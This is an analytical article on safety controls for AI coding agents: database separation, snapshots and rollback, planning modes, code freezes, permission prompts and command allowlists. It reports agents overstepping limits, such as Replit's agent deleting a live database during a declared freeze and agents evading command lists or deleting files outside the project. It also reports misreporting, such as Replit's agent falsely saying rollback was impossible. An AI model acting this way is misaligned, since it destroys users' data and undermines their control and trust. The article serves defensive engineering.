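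Replit probably hadn't shipped the separation by then. Its release notes of 16 May, which present the scanner and the new recovery tools, don't list it, and Replit wrote in its July announcement that apps had used a single database "until now". Replit most likely announced the separation in May as a coming feature, though Plushcap's summary is undated and Replit could have added the line to its post after July. But Replit already knew of the risk. In December 2025 it wrote that it had discovered early in the agent's development, which began in 2024, that direct access to a database was risky because the agent might drop or alter it irreversibly.

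Replit had the idea of separating the databases before the deletion, so the deletion most plausibly affected when the separation launched, and perhaps how quickly Replit made it a default. Railway's delay on deletions has a similar history. Replit's engineers deserve credit for identifying the right fix, but the agent kept working in customers' live databases in the meantime, which reflects less well on the company's priorities.

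### Lemkin's assessment

SaaStr named five problems behind the deletion and reviewed Replit's answer to each. It judged that separate databases would have prevented the loss entirely. It wrote that an agent with access to Replit's documentation would "presumably" describe the recovery options correctly. A planning mode would have let Lemkin keep asking questions during the freeze. SaaStr considered the remaining problem, the freeze itself, unsolved on Replit and every competing product because nothing in the software enforced it.

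SaaStr's assessment is generous, and it carries some weight because SaaStr was the injured party, but the article reports no test of the new version and relies largely on what Replit had announced. The architecture supports what SaaStr said about the separation, at least for new apps and for commands that the agent runs directly. SaaStr was more doubtful about the product category as a whole. It wanted a log of every action an agent takes and a review by an experienced developer before release, and it advised companies to use such tools only for prototypes and non-critical apps for now. Such a reviewer could catch the faulty nightly job, which separate databases cannot do.

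Separating the databases provides part of the protection Lemkin wanted from a freeze. An agent that ignores one can still rewrite code and damage test data, but the production database keeps its structure and records until the user publishes.

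## Snapshots, checkpoints and rollback

An agent that can't reach production can still wreck the code and test data it is working on. Rollback undoes such damage by returning the project to a checkpoint, a state the software saved earlier. Replit already offered rollback when its agent deleted Lemkin's database in July 2025, and Lemkin's data was recovered that way, although the agent had told him rollback wouldn't work.

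### Copy-on-write storage

The obvious way to save a checkpoint is to copy everything. An agent may need a new checkpoint every few minutes, though, and copying a whole disk that often would be slow and expensive. Replit uses copy-on-write storage instead, in which a copy shares the original's data and stores only what later changes. Two of its engineers, Brewster and Chávez, in *Inside Replit’s Snapshot Engine*, explain the design, which works roughly like this:

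1. Replit divides a project's disk into chunks of 16 MiB (about 17 million bytes) and keeps them in Google's cloud storage. The chunks are immutable, meaning that Replit never alters one after writing it.
2. A manifest lists which chunk belongs at each position on the disk.
3. When the agent changes a file, Replit writes a new chunk containing the change and enters it in the current manifest. The old chunk stays where it was.
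4. To save a checkpoint, Replit copies the manifest and leaves the chunks alone.
5. To restore a checkpoint, Replit swaps the current manifest for the saved one.

A 10 GiB disk divided into 16 MiB chunks has 640 chunks. A session that changes five of them adds 80 MiB, less than 1% of the disk, and shares the other 635 with the previous checkpoint. Ten such sessions add 800 MiB, whereas ten full copies would take 100 GiB. Cortex's *Snapshots, copy-on-write, and the economics of agent sandboxes* applies the same arithmetic to a 128 GiB disk, where a session that changes twenty chunks adds at most 320 MiB.

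Replit has to write more data when a change touches more chunks, so small scattered changes are inefficient. A 4 KB update can force it to write a whole new chunk, about 4,000 times as much data, according to Freedman (2025) in *Lessons from Replit and Tiger Data on Storage for Agentic Experimentation*. Reading from cloud storage also takes tens of milliseconds or more, so Replit caches recently used chunks on intermediate servers. Freedman concludes that the design suits files that rarely change, or whose changes sit close together, better than large databases with many small random writes. Tiger Data sells a rival system, but the criticism follows from the chunk size. The limitation matters little for a development database with a few dozen invented orders.

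Replit also keeps a separate copy of each project's code history. Programmers usually record versions of their code with Git, which stores the history in a hidden folder inside the project. An agent with shell access can delete or rewrite that history. Replit's separate copy is append-only, which means it accepts new versions but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones. If the agent erases the project's own history, the separate copy survives.

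### Branching a database

When Replit launched App History, its tool for returning to earlier versions of an app, it relied on the database company Neon for the data. Neon records every change to a database and can use that record to create a branch, a working copy of the database as it stood at a chosen moment. Branches are copy-on-write, so creating one copies no data and takes milliseconds regardless of the database's size, according to Neon's *Higher manual snapshot limit on paid plans* (2026).

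Soto writes that when a user previewed a checkpoint from three days earlier, Replit asked Neon for a branch at the checkpoint's exact time, and Neon started a temporary database server for it. Replit then loaded the matching version of the code. The user could click through the old app, and anything they entered went into the branch, not the current database. If they decided to go back for good, Replit made the branch the app's current database.

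A rollback has to restore code and data together because each depends on the other's structure. Suppose the agent replaces a customer table's "name" column with "first_name" and "last_name" and updates the code to match. If the user then rolls back only the code, the code queries a "name" column that no longer exists, and every page that shows a customer fails. Rolling back only the database causes the opposite mismatch. Neon's *Build versioning / checkpoints for your agent* describes platforms that avoid this by taking a snapshot after each of the agent's changes and storing the snapshot's identifier with the code version, so that they can always retrieve the matching pair.

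Replit also restores the agent's memory to its state at the checkpoint. Otherwise the agent would keep working from a record of changes that no longer exist. But the agent presumably also loses the record of what went wrong, so it may repeat the mistake unless the user explains it.

Replit's guides differ on whether a rollback restores the database by default. *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects it under additional options. Replit's guide to data recovery says a rollback always restores the development database along with the code. The confirmation dialog lists what a rollback will affect, so users can check it before proceeding.

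### The rollback that the agent said was impossible

Replit could already roll back code when App History added database rollback in May 2025. When The Stack covered the deletion in July, it pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes. Lemkin therefore had a documented way to undo the deletion.

According to SaaStr, Replit's agent told Lemkin that rollback did not exist and claimed that it had "destroyed all database versions". Lemkin tried a rollback anyway. In a post quoted in Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*, he wrote that it worked "despite Replit itself telling me" that it wouldn't.

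Ignorance explains the agent's false statement at least as well as deception, which is what SaaStr called it. Masad wrote that the agent hadn't had access to the proper internal documentation, according to the news site LatestLY. Language models often give a plausible answer when they lack information about a feature, and this one was plausible because many systems can't recover a deleted database. The false statement could still have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believes the data is lost may start rebuilding it by hand and miss the period in which rollback would work.

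Replit soon gave the agent access to its documentation, but this is a weak fix under the hierarchy of hazard controls, because the agent still has to find the right page and report it correctly. On 8 August 2025, Replit added suggestions to the project history for when to roll back the code. These are more dependable because users can see them without asking the agent. The release note doesn't connect them with the deletion. A stronger fix would be for the harness to show the restore options automatically whenever a command removes a table.

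SaaStr credited Replit with introducing one-click restore after the incident. Replit's July post, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, presented checkpoints and rollback among the measures against such cases, although both predated the incident. Of the recovery measures Replit offered that summer, only access to documentation was clearly both new and a response to the deletion.

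One click restored Lemkin's live records because they were in the same database as the test data. Now that Replit has separated the databases, a checkpoint rollback never changes the production one. This is sensible, since undoing a failed redesign would otherwise erase every customer order placed since the checkpoint. It also makes lost live data harder to recover, because the user has to restore the production database separately, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish again. An agent with outdated information could now mislead a user in the opposite way, by promising that one click will restore everything.

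### Checkpoints in coding tools

Many coding agents run on a programmer's own computer, where no hosting company takes snapshots of the disk. Their makers instead build checkpoints into the harness, and these checkpoints vary considerably in what they cover.

Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt, but Anthropic warns that checkpoints record only the changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools. Its *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* lists these tools as Write, Edit and NotebookEdit. The user can recover the old text of `notes.txt` if Claude rewrites it with one of them, but rewinding won't bring the file back if Claude runs `rm notes.txt` in the shell. Rewinding also misses most edits by subagents, which the main agent starts to share the work.

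Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, saves more at each checkpoint, but only certain actions trigger one. Google's *Checkpointing* explains that the harness keeps a "shadow" Git repository in the user's home folder, separate from the project's own. When the user approves a tool that modifies files, the harness saves all the project's files, the conversation and the action it was about to take. Because each snapshot covers the whole project, restoring one should also bring back files that a later shell command deleted. But Google names only file-writing tools as triggers, so if the agent deletes something through the shell before it has edited anything, there may be no snapshot to restore. The feature is off by default, and users have to edit a settings file to turn it on.

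Cursor automatically saves the agent's changes in checkpoints, but not the user's manual edits. Its guide doesn't mention shell commands. According to a reply in the company forum thread *Cursor 3*, the harness creates a checkpoint on every prompt that leads the agent to change code. Checkpoints survive a restart but disappear when the user deletes the chat, according to another thread there, *Checkpoint storage question*.

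| | Claude Code | Cursor | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | Yes | No |
| What triggers a checkpoint | Every user prompt | Every prompt on which the agent changes code | The user's approval of a tool that modifies files |
| What it covers | Edits made with the agent's file-editing tools, and the conversation | The agent's changes to the code | All project files, the conversation and the pending action |
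| How long it lasts | The 100 most recent per session, for about 30 days after the last one | Until automatic cleanup or deletion of the chat | No stated limit |
| Changes made by shell commands | Not recorded | Not stated | Included in later snapshots, but shell commands are not a named trigger |

The shell is the most serious gap, because an agent can delete a whole folder with one command. Other products show that a vendor can close it. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a coding agent that saves the project's files each time it modifies a file or runs a command. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, also takes checkpoints before terminal commands. Docker's *Snapshots* describes saving the whole working folder in a similar way at each agent turn.

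But restoring a snapshot of the whole folder can overwrite what the user has typed since it was taken. Anthropic's narrower design is less likely to do this because it records the agent's edits. Hermes avoids the problem by keeping the user's own edits unless they ask for a full restore.

A checkpoint also helps only if the restore works. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly* acknowledged a known bug in which the chat looks reverted but the files stay modified. This is worse than an error message because the user carries on believing the bad changes are gone. In *Restore Checkpoint button missing in local Agent chat despite checkpoints on disk*, another user reported having about 69 checkpoint folders on their machine but no button to restore them. According to *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, the button is missing by design when Cursor's agent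 runs in the cloud. A few forum reports can't show how often restores fail, but they are a good reason to test one before an emergency. Both Anthropic and Cursor advise users to keep their permanent history in Git.

### The limits of undo

Checkpoints and database histories expire. Replit keeps seven days of history for a production database by default, and the owner can shorten this to six hours or turn it off. For customers who use Neon directly, Neon's *History window* is six hours on the free plan and one day by default on paid plans, which customers can extend to 7 or 30 days depending on the plan. If an agent deletes a table on the free plan, the owner has only those six hours to notice. The free plan also limits the history to 1 GB, which an agent could use up by rewriting a large table.

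Rollback is also limited for agents that work on a branch. According to Neon's *Which Postgres providers make it easy to restore a database*, Neon can return only a project's root branch to an earlier moment. The owner of any other branch has to reset it from its parent, which discards all the work on it.

Replit added scheduled daily backups of production databases on 4 September 2026. Each one is a complete copy that doesn't depend on the continuous history, and customers on higher plans can keep them for up to 28 days. But owners have to switch the backups on, and a daily backup can be missing nearly a day of data.

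A full restore also loses whatever customers have done since, so Replit lets owners open a read-only view of the database at an earlier moment instead. An owner who finds that the agent's code deleted six customer records can look them up and enter them again without losing the day's orders. Replit warns that history from before a change of database credentials may not be viewable, so an owner who rightly replaces the password after a leak may lose that view when they need it.

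Checkpoints stored alongside the data can also be lost with it. Gemini CLI's shadow repository is on the same computer as the project, so a command that wipes the user's home folder can destroy both, much as PocketOS lost its database and backups together. Copy-on-write adds to the risk because checkpoints share chunks of data. If the storage provider loses a chunk, every checkpoint that shares it loses it too. A copy held by another company avoids both problems, but it takes up as much space as the original data and somebody has to keep it current.

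Rollback can't reverse a payment or unsend an email, and it can make matters worse. Suppose an agent tests a billing feature with a working payment key and charges forty customers, and the user then rolls the project back. The charges remain, but the app's record of them is gone, so the next billing run may charge the same customers again. The app may also resend emails if it keeps its list of sent messages in the database. Replit advises users to consider external integrations before rolling back. In this example, exporting the record of charges first would preserve it.

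### Does cheap undo justify more autonomy?

Brewster and Chávez argue that reversible development makes it safer to let agents act on their own. Freedman agrees that agents need to try alternatives in parallel and undo the ones that fail. Cline goes furthest, telling users they can let the agent move fast "instead of carefully reviewing every change before approving", because the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero".

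The case for relying on rollback instead of permission prompts is strong when the snapshot covers everything the agent can change. Replit's workspace comes close to this, since the code, the development database and the agent's memory can all return to a checkpoint, and the agent can't write to production directly. A permission prompt before every command there would distract the user and add very little protection. Snapshots that don't copy the full disk also make it practical for an agent to attempt a difficult change three times and keep the best result.

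Cline's claim is much less convincing on a laptop. Cline's snapshots cover the project's files, but a shell command can reach anything the user's account can. In many of the cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, some of the damage was outside the project, and a project checkpoint wouldn't have repaired it.

More autonomy can also cancel the safety benefit of rollback. Suppose rollback can repair 95 of every 100 harmful actions. If users supervise the agent as closely as before, permanent losses fall to a twentieth of their previous number. But if users relax supervision so much that the agent takes twenty times as many harmful actions, permanent losses return to their original level. A less supervised agent may also send more emails and make more purchases, which rollback can't reverse, in which case it would repair fewer than 95 in 100.

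Undo also requires somebody to notice the mistake. A missing table is obvious within minutes, but suppose the agent changes a shop's tax calculation so that it rounds every amount down. The app keeps working, and the owner doesn't find out until the end of the quarter. By then the database history has expired, and a restore would discard three months of orders anyway. Reviewing the agent's changes is one of the main ways to catch such an error early, so a user who reviews less because undo is easy will tend to find these errors too late to undo them.

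Easy rollback makes it reasonable to stop approving individual commands inside a recoverable workspace, but it doesn't remove the need to check the result before it reaches customers. Replit's product works this way, at least for the database. The agent can change the development copy freely, and the user approves the migration when publishing.

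## Planning modes and code freezes

Separate databases and rollback limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, but Lemkin had simply wanted the agent to change nothing until he said so. Replit responded with a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss a project but isn't supposed to change it. If the harness enforces this mode, it can prevent changes during a conversation, but a code freeze has to prevent them across the whole project.

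### Why an instruction couldn't freeze the project

A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change the software, usually because a release is close or somebody is investigating a problem. Lemkin declared his freeze in the chat, which didn't change the agent's tools or credentials. Repeating the instruction may have made the model more likely to comply, but when it produced a delete command anyway, the harness ran it because nothing was in place to block it.

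SaaStr wrote that the agent also kept changing code during the freeze. Replit could perhaps have made the project's files read-only, but doing the same to the shared database would have stopped the live app from saving its users' records.

### Replit's Plan Mode

Masad promised the new mode in his public reply of 20 July 2025. "We heard the 'code freeze' pain loud and clear," he wrote, as quoted by Tessl, a company that makes tools for AI developers. Replit released Plan Mode less than seven weeks later, on 5 September. The link to the mishap is unusually well documented because Masad named the complaint.

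Planning modes weren't new, though. Anthropic had added one to Claude Code in June, a month before the deletion, and the coding assistant Continue had followed, as Tessl also reported. Replit might well have built one eventually without the mishap. Its release note describes the mode as a way to brainstorm and draw up a to-do list, and doesn't mention code freezes.

In Plan Mode, the user can ask questions and have the agent draw up an ordered list of tasks, all without changes to the project's code or data. An earlier version of the guide, Replit's *Plan Mode*, describes a "Start building" button that approves the list and switches the agent to Build mode automatically. The later version, Replit's *Plan mode*, gives the user more choice once a project has its first checkpoint:

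- "Revise" continues the planning, and "Cancel" discards the plan.
- "Build here" approves the plan and starts work in the current session.
- "Build in background" runs the plan as a separate task, whose changes wait for the user's review unless the user has chosen to apply them automatically.

Neither version explains what prevents the agent from making changes while it plans. Replit might withhold the editing tools, or it might only tell the model not to use them.

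Replit's *Plan vs build mode*, a second guide online in November 2026, makes this more worrying because it says planning now happens "without a separate mode". Users ask for a plan or type `/plan`, and should tell Replit explicitly if they want a plan without implementation. That request is a chat instruction, the same kind of protection that failed Lemkin. The two guides contradict each other, perhaps because Replit was partway through changing the product. If the second guide shows where the product is going, Replit is giving up the clearest part of its promise, a mode users can switch on and see.

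In the forum thread *New agent Build & Plan modes*, a user asked Replit's agent whether Plan Mode was guaranteed to prevent changes. The agent replied that it was "NOT 100% guaranteed", and the user concluded that the mode was too dangerous to use. This is weak evidence that Plan Mode allows changes, because the agent was interpreting the documentation and nobody in the thread reported a change. In the same answer, the agent said that planning was free, but according to Replit's current guide, the company charges for all work in Plan Mode.

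### Removing tools, refusing calls and asking nicely

A harness can leave the editing tools out of the list it sends to the model, so the model cannot call them. It can also list the tools but block calls to them. Or it can merely add text telling the model not to edit, which is how Lemkin's freeze worked.

In Continue's plan mode, the harness limits the agent to read-only tools, so it can't use a terminal or create, edit or delete files, according to *What is Plan mode?* However, all tools connected through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting agents to outside services, stay available. If a user has connected a database through an MCP tool that accepts write commands, the agent could presumably delete a table while planning.

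Claude Code's plan mode is harder to classify. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the programmer Armin Ronacher reports that the file-writing tools were still present in this mode, though he had assumed that the tools became read-only. The agent received recurring reminders that it "MUST NOT make any edits", and he could identify no other enforcement. The agent used its ordinary editing tool to write the plan, which is a text file in a dedicated folder.

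Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives a firmer account, in which edits stay blocked until the user approves a plan, except in sessions where the user has made "bypass permissions" available. That setting skips nearly all checks. Anthropic may have tightened the mode since Ronacher looked. Or both accounts may have been accurate all along, because Ronacher habitually runs the agent with all permissions granted and may have been looking at the exception. A tool's presence on the list doesn't show that the harness would carry out every call to it. Ronacher recalls that plan mode used to ask for approval "all the time", which suggests the harness was checking calls even then.

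The block on edits doesn't cover shell commands, which the agent still uses to explore the project. If auto mode is available, a second model reviews these commands during planning by default and lets the approved ones run, so a command that changes something can run if that model misjudges it. Otherwise, the harness asks the user about any command outside a built-in read-only set. In sessions with bypass permissions available, neither check applies, and plan mode relies mostly on the model following its instructions.

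In Cursor's plan mode, the agent researches the code, asks clarifying questions and writes a plan, which the user can edit before clicking to build. Cursor's *Plan Mode* says that planning happens before any code is written, but doesn't specify whether the harness removes the editing tools. In *Why I plan before I build*, the blogger vcrosby22 recalls being in this mode when the agent announced, "I just added that file." The agent may not have added a file, since a model can describe a proposal as finished work. But the mode offers little reassurance if the user has to check the folder to find out.

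In C# Corner's *Cursor Introduces Plan Mode*, Jai Smith, who introduced the feature, credits planning with improving the "quality and accuracy" of the generated code. Safety doesn't seem to have been Cursor's main reason for building Plan Mode.

Planning modes can also cover databases. In its normal mode, the coding agent from the database company Snowflake can run SQL commands that alter data, but *Agent mode and Plan mode*, from Snowflake, describes planning as limited to read-only operations. For a case like Lemkin's, that restriction matters more than a block on editing files.

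### What users do with plans

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The difference suggests that people review a plan more actively than a single command. This is plausible because a plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and describes the work in terms of what the user wanted, while a permission request interrupts the work and may show only a line of shell code.

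The figures don't show that reviewing plans prevents harm. In Claude Code, users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling the agent what to change, so asking for a different button colour counts as a rejection just as catching a dangerous migration does. The 3% rejection rate for permission requests may also be roughly right, if nearly all the commands are harmless. And because the rates are per decision, permission requests can still produce more rejections per task. At these rates, in a task with one plan and fifty permission requests, the user would reject 0.39 plans and 1.5 requests on average.

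A better test would be to plant a dangerous step in some plans and count how many reviewers caught it. Anthropic ran such an experiment on permission prompts but reports none on plans. Anthropic also had a reason to stress how rarely users reject permission prompts, since the article argues for replacing them with automated review.

Plan review should work best when the drastic step is in the plan. If an agent proposes to run `terraform destroy` on a company's servers, a user who knows the command can object before it runs. Review should work less well when the agent and the user have both made the same mistake about which target the command will affect.

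### After the user approves

Lemkin's agent was reacting to empty query results, so a plan written that morning would probably not have mentioned deleting anything. For example, a user might approve a four-step plan to repair a search page, and at the third step the agent might find a table that appears to be empty. If the agent then decides to rebuild the table, the deletion happens well after the user has reviewed the plan.

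Approving the plan can also loosen supervision just as the agent starts to carry it out. In Claude Code, the first option is normally to approve the plan and continue in auto mode, where the second model reviews actions in place of the user. If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, the first option instead approves the plan and turns off further prompts for the session. Users can also choose to approve each edit individually. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

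A planning mode protects a project during the planning stage. Before September 2025, Replit users who asked the agent a question risked having it start implementing the answer, and Plan Mode was meant to prevent that. In the hierarchy of hazard controls, a mode that withholds tools is an engineering control while active, and one that only instructs the model is an administrative control. Neither kind protects the project once building starts, when the outcome depends on what the agent can access.

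Even this protection may not last, because vendors and users value planning modes mainly for other reasons. In *Plan mode is dead*, Nadeem (2026) describes building a desktop coding app around planning and seeing that approach fail. Nadeem argues that plan modes used to serve two purposes, giving the agent precise instructions and helping people understand what they were building, and does not list preventing damage as a third. Nadeem thinks better models are making the first purpose unnecessary and that plan modes are the wrong tool for the second, especially when somebody runs many agents at once. Ronacher had already noted that the coding agent Amp was removing its plan mode. A vendor that sees planning as a way to get better code has little reason to keep a separate mode once the model plans well without one.

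### What an enforced freeze would need

A planning mode usually applies to one conversation, so it can't freeze a whole project. Anthropic states that choosing Plan in Claude Code's desktop app affects only the current session. A second session, a background task or a colleague's agent can still change the same project.

To freeze a project, its owner would first have to revoke the agents' write access, leaving them with read-only access to the files and a read-only database credential. The live app would keep its own credential so that customers could still place orders. This is much easier now that Replit separates the databases.

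The code would also need a protected branch. A branch is a line of development in a code repository, and services such as GitHub can reject changes to a protected branch unless they meet set conditions, such as another person's approval. Finally, the hosting platform would have to block new versions from being published until a person lifted the lock. The agent must not have permission to lift it. If the agent had an administrator's token, it could end the freeze itself.

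Most of these parts exist separately. In Claude Code, users can write rules that deny particular tools, and these rules apply in every mode, including the one that bypasses permissions. Another mode, `dontAsk`, runs only tools the user has approved in advance, so a user who approves only reading gets something close to a freeze for that session. A company can combine such rules with protected branches and a locked release process, but somebody has to set up each part. This is realistic for a software team but much less so for Replit's typical customer, who would need a single switch.

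Replit doesn't appear to have added a code freeze feature. Its release notes from 21 August to 13 November 2026, collected in Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026), don't list one. Some of the new features do hold changes for review. For example, Replit's Cloud Agents propose changes to a company's code, which its engineers check before release. But the Monitoring Agent, announced on 23 October, can publish changes without review. It investigates problems in a live app and attempts repairs, and if the owner turns on an experimental setting called Auto-republish, it publishes the repairs it has validated. If an owner declared a freeze in the chat but forgot about that setting, the agent could still publish a new version of the app.

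## Permission prompts and command lists in coding agents

A planning mode stops protecting a project once the agent starts building. After that, many coding agents rely on permission prompts, in which the harness shows the user a command and waits for approval. Prompts give control to users who read them, but users approve nearly all of them, and many turn them off. Vendors added lists of commands to reduce the number of prompts, but these lists match only the wordings someone anticipated.

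### How the harness decides whether to ask

The decision comes between the model's reply and the running of the command. It typically goes like this:

1. The model proposes an action, such as running `npm test` in the shell.
2. The harness compares the command with its rules. If a deny rule matches, the harness refuses and tells the model so.
3. If an allow rule matches, the harness runs the command without asking.
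4. If no rule matches, the harness shows the command to the user.
5. The user rejects it, approves it once or approves it for good. Approving it for good creates an allow rule, so the harness won't ask about matching commands again.

The order in which the harness checks rules matters when they overlap. A developer might allow all Git commands but deny `git push`, which sends code to a shared server. If the harness checked the allow rule first, the push would go through.

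A permanent approval often covers more than the command that prompted it. In the Cursor forum thread *Dangerous change in last update!*, a user wanted to allow `git status`, which only lists changed files, but the button would have allowed every Git command, including those that discard unsaved changes.

### Auto-approve modes

Most of these products also have a mode that skips the prompts. In Claude Code, it is called "bypass permissions", and the command-line option that turns it on contains the word "dangerously". The equivalents are Run Everything in Cursor, Turbo mode in Google's coding tool Antigravity, and YOLO mode in Gemini CLI. In *Gemini CLI Tips and Tricks*, Osmani advises using YOLO mode with caution. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, long had to choose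 between frequent approvals and a Full Access mode with little oversight.

People turn these modes on partly to save time, Fortune (2026) reported in an article on Alexey Grigorev, whose company DataTalks.Club lost its database to an agent. Grigorev still thought AI assistants saved a lot of time, but he urged others to add the safeguards that had been missing.

Permission prompts are also a nuisance when the user is away, because the agent stops working until someone answers. In *Allow list not respected at all*, a thread on Google's developer forum, an Antigravity user complained that constant requests made it impossible to leave the computer for more than five minutes during a task.

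### Why lists of commands are weak

A command list matches the text of a command, but the damage depends on what the command does. An agent can destroy a file's contents with the shell's delete command, with a short program, by moving another file over it, or by telling Git to discard the changes. Whoever writes a denylist has to foresee all of these, and any harmful command they miss can run. An allowlist is safer because leaving out a harmless command only causes an unnecessary prompt.

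Allowlists are weak in a different way, because one entry can permit almost everything. A user who allows the `python` interpreter so that the agent can run tests also allows it to run any Python program it writes, including one that deletes files. Commands that start a project's own scripts carry the same risk, since the agent can edit the scripts. Anthropic suspends such entries when a user switches Claude Code to auto mode, but concedes that its list of them will always be incomplete.

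The same command can be routine or disastrous depending on its target, and the dangerous part of a long command is easy to miss. In the Cursor forum thread *Critical incident*, a user posted a Windows command that ended by deleting a folder. Almost all of it copied files, so anyone approving it would have had to read to the last few words to see the deletion. A Cursor employee agreed in a reply that a single quoting mistake could make the command delete files somewhere else.

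Agents get around command lists without hostile intent. In *Cursors runs not allowed comands!*, a user who had permitted a command for printing text but not the delete command reported that the agent used the printing command to empty a file. In documentation from around October 2025, Cursor told users that it did not consider its allowlist a security control.

### Cursor drops its denylist

Cursor used to let users keep a denylist of commands that the agent could not run automatically. It removed the denylist in version 1.3 and switched to allowlists to improve security, according to its *Changelog*. AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls* dates the release to July 2025. That is consistent with the Cursor forum thread *Executes commands without permission*, in which positron, who was using a build dated 23 July, was told that the denylist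 was being phased out.

Security research rather than a mishap seems to have prompted Cursor to remove the denylist. Backslash Security had shown that simple manipulation could get commands past it, and claims that this led to the removal. The company has an interest in taking credit, and Cursor's entry doesn't mention it, but the reason Cursor gave is consistent with the claim.

Some users wanted the denylist back. One of them, in *Lack of denylist will bite someone sooner or later*, proposed that the agent check a denylist first, then an allowlist, and ask about everything else. This would have let the user permit Git in general while blocking a few of its commands.

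That proposal is more useful than Backslash's finding suggests. Backslash studied deliberate evasion, but an agent has no reason to disguise a command it runs by mistake, so even a crude rule against deleting whole folders would stop some accidents. Cursor was right not to rely on a denylist alone, but it could have kept one as an extra safeguard, as Anthropic does with Claude Code's deny rules.

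The update also weakened the prompts for some users. In the thread *1.2.4*, a user who had received version 1.3 without asking for it agreed to allowlist a few commands such as `find` and `sort`. The user reported that this turned on automatic running with deletion protection off, and that the agent then deleted code not yet saved in Git. The setting stayed on after the user went back to the older version. Positron reported that the new version moved the keyboard focus to the approval menu, so pressing Enter while editing code could approve a command by accident. Cursor's staff apologised and promised a fix.

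### What the allowlist came to mean

By October 2025, Cursor had introduced a sandbox, which limits the files and networks that a command can reach. The allowlist had previously determined which commands could run without a prompt. In sandbox mode, it applied only to commands running outside the sandbox. An employee wrote in the thread about disallowed commands that "just about anything can run" inside the sandbox.

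Users discovered this from what their agents did. The user who had wanted to allow only `git status` found that the agent had run `git commit`, an unlisted command that records changes in the project's history. An employee replied that the sandbox didn't affect the real file system, but the user pointed out that the commit was real. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, sandboxed commands can read and write the project's own files, so the user was right at least about those.

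In a February 2026 thread about version 2.5, *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation*, an employee admitted that the settings page was misleading because it showed the allowlist as active when sandbox mode ignored it. The user who started the thread also reported that a separate setting requiring confirmation for Git commands that change a project had disappeared. Users could restore the old behaviour by switching on an option called Legacy Terminal Tool, although its name doesn't mention permissions.

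Cursor's default auto-run setting drew the angriest complaints. In *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, a user who had opened the entire disk as a project found that the agent could run any command on it. An employee answered that the sandbox confines the agent to the folder the user opens, so it offers no protection when that folder is the whole disk. The user replied by asking about companies that keep all their code in one project.

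The employee's defence holds for files outside the project, which a working sandbox protects better than any list. It is weaker for files inside the project, where most of the user's work is. A user in *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?* reported that a sandboxed command had deleted project files, with no way to reject the change afterwards. Git can't restore such files either if the user never committed them.

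Other users thought Cursor asked too often. In *Cursor arbitrarily blocking commands and not allowing them to be added*, a thread from around December 2025, a user pleaded with Cursor to stop blocking harmless commands. In May 2026, Cursor retired its option to ask about every command, though an empty allowlist has the same effect. A week later it introduced Auto-review as the recommended default. In this mode, a second model checks commands that neither the allowlist nor the sandbox covers. Cursor warned in its announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, that this was not a security boundary, and advised people who want strict control to use the allowlist and approve calls themselves.

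Cursor also promoted the new mode inside the prompts. According to a complaint titled *Run mode not respected*, the prompt for a single command included a pre-ticked box that switched the user to Auto-review. If so, approving one command changed the rules for all later ones, as it had in July 2025.

Cursor's statements can leave it unclear whether the agent will ask before running a command. Cursor's *Agent Security* says that terminal commands need approval by default, but *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, says that Auto-review is the default for new users.

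### File protection that missed the terminal

Cursor's File-Deletion Protection setting stops the agent from deleting files automatically, and its External-File Protection setting stops it from automatically changing files outside the project. For at least a year, neither reliably covered terminal commands.

A user had reported the gap by mid-2025 in *Delete file protection doesn't protect agent use system commands to delete files*. *Cursor Deleted my D Drive* describes how a user lost most of a drive in early 2026 with both settings on. Both were also on in *Cursor just deleted itself + github + more*, when a user asked the agent to remove an unwanted add-on and it deleted files throughout the user's Windows folder.

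In the thread *Critical incident*, a user reported that an agent on a Windows machine had left the project and deleted the Documents folder. A Cursor employee replied that External-File Protection limits only the agent's tools for editing and writing files, not terminal commands. Windows also had no equivalent of the sandbox that Cursor uses on Macs, so any command the agent was allowed to run had the user's permissions across the whole disk. The employee recommended turning off automatic running, taking delete commands off the allowlist and doing risky work on a separate machine, but gave no date for a change to the product.

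Cursor did fix a narrower fault. In *Agents deleting files outside workspace without confirmation?*, a user showed in March 2026 that the agent's built-in delete tool ignored External-File Protection. Staff confirmed the bug and later announced a fix. But the fix did not cover shell commands, which had caused the larger losses. Around August 2026, in *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, an employee explained that these commands still bypassed File-Deletion Protection.

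Cursor's current guide lists `rm`, the shell's delete command, as covered by File-Deletion Protection. Cursor may have extended the protection since those replies, or the guide may be wrong. Users who depend on the setting have good reason to test it on a file they don't need.

### Google's two deletions

On 21 July 2025, days after Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, Google's Gemini CLI lost files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager experimenting with vibe coding, after he asked it to move them to a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. Each file then replaced the one before it, and only the last remained.

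A command list would not have helped much, because the agent never needed a delete command. A prompt would have shown Gupta an ordinary request to move a file. The harness or the agent needed to check that the folder existed before moving anything into it.

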